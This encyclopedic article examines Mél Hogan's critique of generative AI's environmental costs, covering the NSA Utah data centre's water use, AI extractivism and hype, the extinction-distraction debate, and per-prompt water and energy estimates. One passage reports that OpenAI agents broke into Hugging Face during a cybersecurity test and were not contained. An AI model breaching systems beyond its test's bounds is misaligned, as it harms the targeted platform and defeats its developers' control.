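# Mél Hogan's critique of the environmental costs of generative AI

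## Who Mél Hogan is and how the work on data centres began

Mél Hogan is a Canadian media scholar who studies data centres, the buildings full of computers that run the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). In essays, lectures and a podcast, Hogan argues that generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, is an extractive industry in which companies take minerals, water, energy and data from many places and book the profit elsewhere, while hype keeps the money coming. Hogan also argues that more efficient machines will not remove the harm. Hogan began this research about a decade before ChatGPT. An early subject was a US intelligence agency's data centre in Utah, which cooled its servers with water from a small city's public supply.

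### Career and roles

Hogan completed a doctorate in communication at Concordia University in 2012, according to the Feminist Media Studio's *Mél Hogan*. Hogan then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Colorado and a post at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago before moving to the University of Calgary in 2016. The Calgary post was the first at a Canadian university to combine media studies and the environment, according to *Mél Hogan*, an entry in Monoskop, an online encyclopedia of art and media. Hogan is now an associate professor in Film and Media at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, though some biographies still list Calgary, including the author note under the announcement of Hogan's lecture *Data Refineries* (2026).

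Hogan has directed the Environmental Media Lab, a network of scholars, artists and activists, since 2019 and edits its journal, *Heliotrope*. The journal opened in September 2020 for what the lab calls "short think-and-feel pieces" on media, technology and the environment, and contributors need not worry about being academic enough. The podcast *The Data Fix* began in January 2023. Hogan describes it in *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan* as "a lefty pod about perpetual tech promises", and released episode 95 on 30 November 2026.

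In the Queen's University staff profile *Mél Hogan*, Hogan tells prospective students that historical, cultural and ethnographic projects are a good fit, but technical problem-solving and quantitative social science are not. Hogan supervises only students who use no generative AI in their theses. Hogan's published work has much the same focus. It interprets an industry that other people measure, so any figures the argument relies on need checking against those measurements.

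### How a data centre uses power and water

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines a data centre as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. It contains racks of servers, computers that store data and answer requests from elsewhere. AI companies use data centres for training and inference. Training means building a model from data, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference means running the finished model each time someone makes a request.

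Servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity on average, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported by the Pew Research Center. The IEA says a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a hyperscale AI centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households use. Hyperscale centres are warehouse-sized sites that cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run or lease.

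Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and they fail if that heat isn't removed. Removing it is getting harder as chips get denser. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

Operators have two main ways of getting rid of the heat. Evaporative cooling releases heat into the air by turning water to vapour, so operators have to keep adding water. Dry and closed-loop systems recirculate the same liquid and release its heat to the outside air through fans or chillers. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centres and public water systems, explains that evaporative cooling uses far more water at the site but less electricity.

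Because of this trade-off, any claim about a data centre's water use needs to distinguish withdrawal from consumption, and on-site from off-site water. Withdrawal is all the water that a site takes from a source, and consumption is the part that it does not return, mostly because the water has evaporated. On-site water cools the data centre. Off-site water is what power plants use to generate its electricity, possibly in a different river basin, as *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use, describes an extreme case in which the researchers' own data centre had a closed loop and consumed no water on site, so all of its water consumption happened at power plants. The same computation in a building with cooling towers could have had a very different water footprint.

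### The Utah Data Center

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's mass surveillance of phone and internet traffic. The NSA was then finishing a $1.7 billion data centre in Bluffdale, about 25 miles south of Salt Lake City. Most commentators wrote about the law and privacy, but Hogan (2015) wrote about the data centre's water use in *Data Flows and Water Woes*, a paper for the journal *Big Data & Society*.

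Hogan reasons that mass surveillance requires storage, which requires servers that need cooling. In Bluffdale, that cooling used city water, in one of the driest states in the country. A secret programme of the national government therefore depended on a public utility, which people could perhaps influence even if they could do nothing about the programme itself. Hogan then considers how private companies' data centres affect landscapes and local economies. The work draws on new materialism, a school of thought that treats physical things such as water as playing a part in events rather than just being their setting.

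Hogan also compared two habits in an interview with the digital labour researcher Sarah T. Roberts, published as Roberts's *Data Flows and Water Woes* (2015). She said that people treat the environment as if it could not run out, and that they feel similarly compelled to record all human activity. In her view, a scholar can document both habits together by studying the NSA's water use. This comparison is an interpretation that no measurement could confirm or refute.

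The NSA published almost nothing about the site, so Hogan relied on unusual sources. Hogan told Roberts that the information came from a parody of a government website, the Snowden documents, and news stories about activists who tried to get the water shut off, flew a balloon over the building and adopted the highway that leads to it. These sources are useful for studying how a secret building becomes a public issue, but they are poor evidence of how much water it uses.

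Better evidence exists on that point. The local broadcaster KSL reported the early forecasts of water use in *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate*, as did the Associated Press in a 2014 story that cited the US Army Corps of Engineers. Journalists obtained the city's records of actual use on several occasions. The Associated Press reported the first set, and later ones appear in the Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* and in a story carried by Grist. The daily averages below are calculated from the monthly and yearly totals.

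| Period | Gallons a day | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening | up to 1.7 million | forecast | KSL |
| Before opening | 1 million | Army Corps forecast | Associated Press |
| July 2013, the peak month in the first records | 200,000 | city records | Associated Press |
| June 2021 to May 2022 | 351,000 | city records | Standard-Examiner |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 345,000 | city records | Grist |

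Hogan refers in the paper's abstract to "the million of gallons of water it requires daily". That figure fits the forecasts, but it is about five times the peak of 2013 and nearly three times the use of recent years. In 2014 James Bamford, who has written several books on the NSA, told the Associated Press that the centre was probably not fully running yet. This was a plausible explanation for the gap at the time, but it is less convincing a decade later, since the site still uses about a fifth of the 1.7 million gallons first forecast.

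Even the high forecasts were small compared with other water uses. The local water district planned for 1,000 to 2,000 acre-feet a year, and its chief engineer told KSL that the lower figure was about 1% of the district's demand, similar to that of a soft drink bottling plant. The NSA's latest yearly total is about 390 acre-feet, while Grist reported that one golf resort in southern Utah used 943.

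The Bluffdale records also show why the distinction between withdrawal and consumption matters. In 2021–22 the NSA withdrew about 128 million gallons, and a spokesperson told the Standard-Examiner that it had returned 34.5 million of them, to the city in summer and to the Jordan River in winter. On those figures, it consumed about 93.5 million gallons, 27% less than it withdrew. But the summer share was used to water grass in a city park and a nearby subdivision, where much of it presumably evaporated too, so consumption by a strict count would be somewhat higher.

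### Public water and secret use

Even if the NSA used less water than critics feared, there is a much stronger case for concern about who controls the water and who may know about it. Hogan told Roberts that the NSA servers' reliance on water raises questions about the ownership of natural resources, and Bluffdale's conduct supports her point. When the *Salt Lake Tribune* asked for records of the public water the city was selling to the agency, the city refused, citing the NSA's objection that their release could threaten the site's security. The city released the records only after a March 2014 order from the state records committee.

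The OffNow coalition had already campaigned for state laws to cut off water and power to NSA sites, and legislators in Utah, Maryland, California, Oklahoma and Indiana had introduced bills against the agency, according to WBUR's *'Turn Off The Water' Says Coalition Against NSA Spying* (2014). Utah's bill passed one committee and then died, so focusing on the water supply helped opponents draw attention to the surveillance but didn't give them the power to stop it.

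Critics also objected to the price. The NSA paid $2.05 per thousand gallons while other high-volume businesses paid $3.35, according to Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014). The rate alone was a subsidy, but the contract also set a minimum payment, which was about $29,000 a month in July 2013. For that month's 6.2 million gallons, the minimum works out to roughly $4.70 per thousand, more than the ordinary business rate. Bluffdale also gained infrastructure. The federal government paid $7 million for works leading to the site and another $5 million for works to bring used water back, according to KSL, and the city manager described the project as a significant benefit. Hogan's worry about local economies is reasonable, but Bluffdale is not a clear example of a city that lost out.

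In the interview with Roberts, Hogan called the NSA site "illustrative of a much larger phenomenon", but it is a poor illustration of how much water data centres use, because that depends heavily on the cooling system. Grist reported that the DataBank campus in the same city used 7.7 million gallons in the latest year, against the NSA's 126 million, although DataBank had 2.5 times the data centre space. Per square foot, the NSA used about forty times as much, though floor space is a rough measure because one building may hold far busier machines than another. Utah had 48 operating data centres by April 2026, according to the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026), and nobody could infer the water use of the other 47 from this one.

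Commercial data centres have also kept their water use secret. Grist found that in 2018 the city of Eagle Mountain, also in Utah, agreed to keep the monthly water use of a Meta data centre confidential and to alert the company whenever someone asked for its records. In The Dalles, an Oregon city of 16,000, Google paid for the city's lawsuit against a local newspaper that had requested the company's water figures, Fortune (2026) reported. Google's data centres there had used about a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Hogan chose a telling case of secrecy early, but one site in 2015 could show only that such an arrangement was possible. The later cases showed that companies make similar arrangements.

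Utah has since passed a law that, from 1 July 2026, requires operators of new large data centres to report their yearly water withdrawals. The state will publish these figures even if a company claims confidentiality for everything else, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*. Centres that were already operating, including the NSA's, are exempt, so anyone who wants the NSA centre's figures will still have to ask Bluffdale.

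### Critical data center studies

Others looked at the internet this way too. *The making of critical data center studies* (Edwards, Cooper and Hogan, 2025; dated 2024 in some bibliographies) describes how scholars, journalists and artists from outside engineering built up a field around the data centre. They ask how technology companies buy land, which policies help those companies, and how their buildings connect to power grids and other public works. Early work in the field aimed to show that "the cloud" consists of buildings. The article argues that the field has since moved on to efficiency, policy, popular culture and environmental destruction. Hogan and her co-author Edwards took up environmental destruction in a podcast episode, *Damage, with Dustin Edwards* (2025), which pairs data centres with copper mines.

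A shared reading list, *Critical Data Center Studies*, shows the field's range. It includes anthropology, sound art, zines and engineers' estimates of energy and water use, so a critical approach can include measurement. Hogan's entries begin in 2013 with an article on Facebook's data storage centres and turn to AI in 2024.

The main works in which Hogan addresses AI are of several kinds:

- *The Data Fix* (since January 2023), a podcast of conversations with researchers, journalists, artists and activists.
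- "The Fumes of AI" (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*.
- "Extractive AI" (2024), a policy essay written with Théo Lepage-Richer.
- "AI is a Hot Mess" (2024), a contribution to the book *Training the Archive*.
- *Predictions (Volume 1)*, by Hogan, Laser and Ongweso, an edited book of short forecasts by scholars and writers, on subjects from minerals to loneliness.
- *Data Refineries* (18 November 2026), a public lecture at the University of Regina on Canadian resistance to AI data centres.

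## The essays: AI as an extractive industry sustained by hype

In 2024, Hogan's work turned to AI and widened from buildings and their water use to the money and promises behind the industry. "The Fumes of AI" appeared in a special issue of the journal Critical AI on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, cite it in passing among works on whether generative AI is bad, harmful or "bullshit", and add that such works often conclude that it is.

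The central claim of Hogan and Lepage-Richer's *Extractive AI* is that all AI models, however much they differ in design and use, "intensify extractivism" wherever people deploy them. The essay's web page dates it to October 2021, but the essay cites news stories from as late as March 2024.

### Minerals, oil and computing power

Climate justice movements oppose extractivism, the removal of resources from one place for profit made elsewhere, and Hogan and Lepage-Richer extend this criticism to AI. They count companies' use of text and pictures from the internet to train models as extraction, but they focus more on AI's ties to mines, fossil fuel companies and the economic system that supports both.

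Hogan and Lepage-Richer write that AI hardware needs neodymium, cerium, praseodymium, cobalt, nickel and lithium. Companies often mine these in conflict zones with weak labour rules, using methods that destroy habitats and contaminate groundwater. The plants that process the minerals emit carbon and toxins. They say most carbon reporting rules don't cover these plants, but they don't name any such rule. They add that silicon, which is used to make chips, is among the most energy-intensive industrial materials.

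Nearly all of this is also true of a phone or a games console. Lithium, cobalt and nickel are best known as battery metals. *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026), a study of how children think about AI's environmental costs, links copper, cobalt and lithium to the production of AI chips, servers and networking equipment. But servers and networks used such materials long before ChatGPT. Hogan and Lepage-Richer give no figure for AI's share of demand for any mineral, so they show that AI companies take part in a destructive trade but not how much those companies enlarge it.

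Harms common to all electronics still count against AI, but only in proportion to the extra hardware that AI companies order. The mining behind a new building full of chips counts if the company would not otherwise have bought them, whereas replacing servers that were already due for replacement adds little to the harm attributable to AI.

Hogan and Lepage-Richer next link cloud companies to oil. They write that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle came to Saudi Arabia through major partnerships with oil companies such as the state-owned Aramco, which supply energy for data centres in one of the hottest and driest regions on earth. They also cite a first-hand account from Kazakhstan, published in *Logic* magazine, of how an oil company's move to the cloud exposed its workers to closer surveillance.

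The evidence for the Saudi partnerships is uneven. For Google, the essay links to Aramco's own 2020 announcement, which predates ChatGPT by two years and concerns cloud services in general. For the other three companies, it links to news stories whose headlines are about new data centres in the region, not deals with oil companies. Some of the essay's other links also don't fully support its claims. Hogan and Lepage-Richer write that cloud companies have enough influence to revive "defunct coal plants", but the headline of the Bloomberg story they link to is about old plants "sticking around", which is also bad for the climate but is not a revival. For the warning that AI could "siphon public waters towards private tech profits", they link to Hogan's 2015 paper, whose main case is the NSA, a government agency.

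*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) supports a stronger version of the oil argument. It points out that most debate concerns either AI's potential environmental benefits or its own footprint, and leaves out harm from what people do with AI, for example in fossil fuel extraction, mining and marketing. If AI software helps an oil company extract more oil, the resulting emissions are a consequence of AI in a way that the pollution from a cobalt mine may not be. Those emissions would be just as large if the data centre running the software used only solar power.

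The essay is most specific to AI when it discusses computing power. Companies used to run their own data centres, but few can afford the computing that AI requires, so they rent it from hyperscale centres. Only a few technology companies and investors can afford to build these. In Hogan and Lepage-Richer's account, owning the centres lets them put pressure on governments and power companies, and choose which start-ups and laboratories get access, favouring those that share their idea of the future. The essay draws on Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, who attributes recent advances in AI to a few companies' concentrated data and computing resources rather than to scientific breakthroughs.

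High fixed costs do favour large companies, and anyone can check who owns the hyperscale centres. How the owners use their position is harder to establish, and the essay offers little evidence that any laboratory lost access because its vision was unwelcome. Hogan was still pursuing the subject in October 2026, when the podcast had the economist Cecilia Rikap as a guest. In the episode notes, Hogan recommended Rikap's case for focusing on the three largest cloud businesses, those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

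Hogan and Lepage-Richer conclude that policymakers should treat AI as an "agenda-setting industry" and not as a single technology. They mean that investment in AI determines what else a society builds. Money put into AI goes to mining, oil, gas and the military, and natural resources come to seem worthless until someone extracts them. For the same reason, they expect little from attempts to make AI more efficient.

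This is interpretation, and some of it goes further than the evidence. A small model that runs on a laptop is also AI, and it is hard to see how it would intensify mining wherever someone used it. Hogan and Lepage-Richer also call AI "largely the marketing tactic of the billionaire and trillionaire class", which shows whom they oppose but can't be tested. Another difficulty is that they quote the social theorist Murray Bookchin, who warned against blaming technology for damage caused by a market society whose rule is "grow or die". They accept that technology did not create this rule and call it "another catalyst". If so, the case against AI in particular depends on how strong a catalyst it is, which is a quantitative question.

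### How hype brings in the money

Extraction on this scale needs investors, and Hogan argues that hype keeps them paying. *Extractive AI* describes chief executives promising that everyone will soon have affordable personal healthcare and education. It argues that industry leaders work harder to keep up the excitement as criticism of AI grows.

The introduction to *Predictions* (2026), by Hogan, Laser and Ongweso, develops this idea by treating a forecast as an act that can help bring about what it describes. Their example is Moore's law, the forecast that engineers would keep fitting more computing power onto a chip. It came true partly because chip companies used it as a timetable for investment. They write that AI is the latest hype to secure investment in this way, and that governments have joined in with hundreds of billions of dollars. The money pays for what they call "a vast material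 machine" of power supplies, chip factories and data centres. Hype is therefore part of their argument about extraction, because promises about the future cause mining and construction now.

*(Un)Stable Diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024), the introduction to a journal issue in which Hogan also published, states the financial claim most exactly. It says that the big AI companies probably could not afford the computing needed to train their models without the attention and hope around generative AI. This could be checked against company accounts, and it would stop being true of any company whose customers paid enough to cover its costs.

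Critics can also add to hype. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its product but changes the tone from hopeful to alarmed. Hogan and colleagues admit that some academics do this, partly because alarm helps to win grants, though they hold "techbros" mainly responsible. Parts of *Extractive AI* are open to the same charge. Hogan and Lepage-Richer warn that AI is "infiltrating almost all systems and institutions", which will then be unable to get free of it. An AI company might well make the same forecast to promote its product.

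The word "hype" covers two complaints. One is that AI doesn't work as advertised. The introduction to *Predictions* comes close to this complaint when its editors write that chatbots often miss how reality looks and feels, and that hallucinations, the false statements chatbots make with confidence, "are taking over". Offert and Dhaliwal had already warned fellow critics against relying on such failures. Their example is the extra fingers that image generators used to add to human hands, which many critiques cited as evidence before newer models stopped producing them. They also object to judging a system from one bad answer, since the same request can produce a different answer the next time.

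By late 2026 this first complaint no longer holds as a general claim about AI. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about the limits of what computers can efficiently approximate, along with a computer-checkable version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Models still make mistakes, but a proof that has been checked does more than sound convincing.

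The other complaint is that promises attract money and political favour before anyone can tell whether they will come true. Success in mathematics doesn't answer that complaint. Britain's railways worked well in the 1840s, but investors still lost fortunes on lines that should never have been planned. Likewise, a model that proves theorems may fail to bring everyone affordable healthcare or earn back the cost of its data centres.

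Some of AI's opponents would drop the word "hype". In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer call it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening, citing job losses and the technology industry's alliance with the far right. People who expect AI to collapse like a bad investment may not prepare for it to last.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Hogan and Lepage-Richer consider hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential risk especially useful to the industry. AGI is the idea of a machine that can match people across the full range of mental work. Existential risk is the danger that such a machine, or another cause, could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The essay calls both ideas dubious and argues that they "do little but distract" governments, the press and the public from AI's present effect on the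 environment. While policymakers discuss a hypothetical catastrophe, they look less closely at AI's links to mining, fossil fuels, property and the military, and the industry avoids rules that would cost it money.

*Nature* made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public should assess risk, criticized the editorial.

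Hogan makes the argument in most detail in *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a paper on how a set of AI principles came about. It starts in the 1970s, when biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some of them called for a voluntary halt to the research, and in 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed on safety measures under which the work could resume. Many scientists remember this as responsible self-regulation, but Blue and Hogan side with critics who say it let the people developing a technology decide which of its dangers deserved discussion.

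In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only meeting on AI at the same place. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan argue that the process promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They also argue that it gave the public little say and strengthened the industry's control over how governments would regulate AI. They note that well-known critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender neither attended the meeting nor signed the principles. The paper ends by calling the principles a "harmful diversion".

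The comparison with 1975 is the paper's best argument. Paul Berg, who organised the original meeting, later warned that self-regulation of this kind comes too late once corporate scientists dominate a field, and industry was already present at the 2017 meeting. Blue and Hogan are less reliable on the ideas they oppose. They wrongly attribute effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible with limited resources, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrongly say that it advocates wealth creation.

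The paper also doesn't measure any diversion. It shows what the organisers chose to discuss, but not what governments would have done about present harms without the meeting. The environment is only one of those harms it lists. In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Blue and Hogan thought a pause very unlikely, given the companies' interest in profit. But a pause would probably have reduced demand for computing power for a while, so people worried about extinction and people worried about electricity use could both have supported one.

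*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested part of the distraction claim. Each participant saw news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not make their concern about immediate harms go away.

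This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a limited capacity for worry and that extinction uses it up. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support a conclusion that broad. Hogan and Lepage-Richer's claim is about environmental harm, whereas the examples Hoes gave when announcing the result were bias, misinformation and job loss. The experiments also used only a few headlines in a survey, while McKelvey and colleagues report that the 2023 open letter shaped months of news coverage.

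More importantly, the experiments tested members of the public, while much of the distraction claim is about governments. A person can worry about two things at once without neglecting either, but a legislature has limited time, and a minister who meets AI executives about extinction may not get round to asking about their water use. Lobbying could shift that agenda without changing public opinion. Hoes qualified her claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

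Better evidence would come from comparing records of meetings, draft laws and lobbying over time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, but opinion surveys cannot show which subjects officials dropped to make room for others. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI, more than the fear of it, is skewing debates about AI's effects on society because companies keep presenting AGI as imminent. A government that expects AGI soon may be more willing to approve a power station for it, but neither Hogan's essays nor the experiments establish how often this has happened.

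### If AI is highly capable

By 2026, Hogan had become less dismissive of the idea of dangerous AI. On 31 August the podcast released the episode "Rogue", with the critic Eryk Salvaggio. In the episode notes, Hogan asks when AI is really "going rogue" and when its makers have just been careless in overseeing it. According to the notes, a person can disbelieve the companies' "doom-hype" and still be "a bit worried" about where AI is heading.

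That same month, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The incident is consistent with both explanations in Hogan's question, since the agents were capable enough to break in and OpenAI failed to contain them. But it weakens the distraction claim, which depends on a clear line between present harms and "highly hypothetical" future ones. A break-in is very far from extinction, but a developer has already lost control of an AI system.

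Other parts of the critique don't depend on AI being weak. The AI institute at Clarkson University, which builds with AI and also keeps a public file of criticisms of it, notes that most of them are more serious if AI works. This is true of much of Hogan's argument. Mining for chip materials pollutes rivers whatever the chips are used for, and if AI is useful, companies will order more chips. Better software could help oil companies find and extract more oil. Control over computing power also becomes more valuable, and more worrying, when computers can do work that only experts could do before. Whittaker's remark about data and computing resources still holds too, because if money and machines can buy such abilities, it matters a great deal who has them.

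The suggestion that AI is mostly marketing does not hold up. If AI produced nothing of value, it would be easy to decide whether its environmental harm was justified, because any amount of water or cobalt would be too much. Once it helps with mathematics or medicine, a critic has to compare the harm with the benefit and ask who receives each. Hogan and Lepage-Richer say that any gains from generative AI should be considered in relation to its dependence on resource extraction and fossil fuels, but they do not attempt the comparison themselves.

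## The figures: water, energy and emissions

In *Extractive AI*, Hogan and Lepage-Richer give four figures for AI's environmental costs, all taken from news coverage. ChatGPT "drinks" a bottle of water for every 20 to 50 questions. Training GPT-3, the model that ChatGPT grew out of, took 700,000 litres of water. The AI industry could use as much energy as the Netherlands, and hyperscale data centres already use 1–4% of the world's energy. Their argument doesn't depend heavily on these numbers, since they hold that AI's extractivism "is not an accounting problem". But readers can check the numbers, and some have held up better than others.

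### The bottle and the 700,000 litres

Both water figures come from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a study from the group of Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. Nobody metered the water. The researchers estimated how much electricity the model's servers used and multiplied it by the water needed for each kilowatt-hour:

water consumed = server electricity × (on-site water per kWh + overhead × off-site water per kWh)

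The overhead is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the servers. It is 1.17 for Microsoft's US data centres, so cooling and other equipment add 17% to the servers' electricity use. For the same data centres, Li and colleagues put on-site water use at 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, a figure from Microsoft's reports, and off-site use at 3.14 litres, an estimate of the US average for power generation.

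Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. At 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, about 700,000 litres evaporated on site. Power plants account for another 4.7 million litres, for a total of 5.4 million. OpenAI has not said where it trained the model, so even the on-site figure assumes an average Microsoft data centre.

The current version of the study assumes that a single reply uses 4 watt-hours, based on OpenAI's remark that GPT-3 could generate 100 pages of text with about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. At the US average for water use, each reply takes 2.2 ml on site and 14.7 ml at power plants. Half a litre is then enough for about 30 replies, and only 65 ml of that evaporates at the data centre.

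The essay's two water figures measure different things. The bottle figure consists mostly of water used by power plants, which the 700,000-litre figure excludes. Hogan and Lepage-Richer accurately describe the 700,000 litres as water that kept servers from overheating, but they understate their case by using this figure, because the study's full total is nearly eight times as high.

The estimate of how many ChatGPT queries use a bottle of water has also changed. Business Insider's *ChatGPT needs to 'drink' a water bottle's worth of fresh water* (2023), whose headline the essay quotes, gave a range of 20 to 50 questions. By September, Fortune (2023) was reporting 5 to 50 prompts, and the current version of the study gives 10 to 50 replies. The range is wide mostly because water use varies with the servers' location and the weather.

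### Would a warmer site have used more?

Hogan and Lepage-Richer write that very few journalists noted how much more water GPT-3's training would have needed in a warmer place. Business Insider did not mention it, but the page the essay links to for the 700,000-litre figure does. In that interview, *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (Syed, 2023), Ren says the figure would have been three times as high if the model had been trained in Microsoft's data centres in Asia.

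The study's own site-by-site estimates only partly support the idea that heat is what matters:

| Site | On-site water for training (million litres) | On-site and off-site together (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 0.71 | 5.4 |
| Arizona | 2.10 | 9.6 |
| Texas | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Washington state | 1.22 | 15.3 |
| Indonesia (planned) | 2.45 | 6.3 |
| India (planned) | 0 | 6.3 |

Arizona and Indonesia fit the essay's remark. Texas is hot too, but its on-site water figure is less than half the US average, and Microsoft projected no on-site water use for its Indian site. The type of cooling can matter more than the climate. When Li and colleagues include off-site water, Indonesia is only about 16% above the US average, and Washington, which is not especially hot, has the highest figure on the list.

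Washington State gets most of its electricity from dams, and water evaporates from the reservoirs behind them. Analysts use different conventions to decide how much of that evaporation to attribute to the electricity. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, gives an American example in which hydropower consumes 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if the analyst counts all the evaporation. The figure falls to 4.3 litres if the analyst subtracts what would have evaporated without the dam and divides the rest between electricity and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation. Choices like this, along with others about scope and data, can make one estimate of US data centre water use about 24 times another.

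### Google's five drops

In August 2025 Google published the first figures from a large AI company's own working servers. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 ml of water, or about five drops, and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. Their electricity figure, measured in May 2025, includes the power used by idle machines and cooling. They estimated the water use by multiplying the servers' electricity by the average on-site water consumption of Google's data centres, 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour.

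The headline that Hogan and Lepage-Richer quote implies 10 to 25 ml per question, or 40 to 100 times as much as Google's figure. Part of that gap comes from what each side counted. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's systemic environmental risks, points out that Google left out the water used to generate electricity. Adding it at the rate that Li and colleagues used gives a fairer comparison:

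| Per reply | GPT-3, US average | Median Gemini text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, with overhead | 4.7 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| On-site water | 2.2 ml | 0.26 ml |
| Off-site water | 14.7 ml | about 0.75 ml |
| Total water | 16.9 ml | about 1 ml |

So five drops becomes about twenty, which still leaves a roughly seventeenfold gap. Nearly all of that gap comes from electricity use. Google's data centres actually evaporate about twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as Microsoft's American ones.

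GPT-3 dates from 2020 and used all of its 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for every word, whereas Gemini models activate only part of theirs. Google also processes many prompts together on chips it designed for the purpose. The requests may also differ in length, since Li and colleagues assumed up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output, and Google's median prompt may well be shorter. Even so, 4 watt-hours was not an unreasonable assumption for 2023. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's median energy use per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024.

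Google's comparison of its water figure with earlier estimates is less fair than it looks. Elsworth and colleagues write that 0.26 ml is orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 ml. The 50 ml figure is the top of Li and colleagues' range and includes power plant water, which Google's figure leaves out. If both figures count only on-site water, the difference is a little over eightfold. Ren told The Verge that Google was "hiding the critical information", according to PC Gamer's *'They're just hiding the critical information'*.

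The emissions figure depends on a similar choice. Google subtracts the clean power it buys, which lowers its emissions from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids it uses, to 94. Without that credit, the median prompt would cause about 0.09 grams, which is three times the published figure but still very little.

A much worse version of the bottle claim also circulates. In 2024 the Washington Post published an estimate, made with Ren, that writing a single 100-word email with GPT-4 consumed a whole bottle of water. Masley's *I might have found the specific way* points out that this was about 30 times Ren's figure for GPT-3. In an email quoted in Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, Ren has since said that the estimate "should not be used" for today's systems. EcoLogits, an independent group that models AI's footprint, now puts such an email at about 6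 ml. Hogan and Lepage-Richer did not use the bottle-per-email figure, so its withdrawal doesn't count against them. The figure they used was a reasonable estimate for an early model but is now probably several times too high for an ordinary question.

### What a text prompt leaves out

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to describe a typical prompt, because a small share of prompts use far more electricity than the rest and would pull the average up. But calculating the total for all prompts requires the average, including those heavy prompts. Their figure also covers only text prompts and leaves out training.

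Generating video takes far more energy and water than generating text. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) estimate that an AI image uses 2.9 watt-hours and a long, high-resolution video clip more than 415. They estimate that generating the electricity for such a clip consumes 4.1 litres of water, which would fall to about 1.3 litres at Li and colleagues' lower rate for power plants. By either estimate, a bottle of water is too low a figure for one of these clips, though it is far too high for an email.

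The energy use of agents is harder to estimate because one agent may call a model twice and another hundreds of times. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude from published estimates that an agent can use from ten to thousands of times as much energy as a single answer. The IEA also says that video, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text tasks.

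The 700,000-litre figure for training is badly out of date. Aczel and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours of electricity, around 40 to 55 times as much as GPT-3, and that power plants consumed about 600 million litres of water to supply it. At Li and colleagues' lower rate of water use per kilowatt-hour, the total would still be 160 to 220 million litres. Newer models have probably needed more electricity, but their makers don't publish how much.

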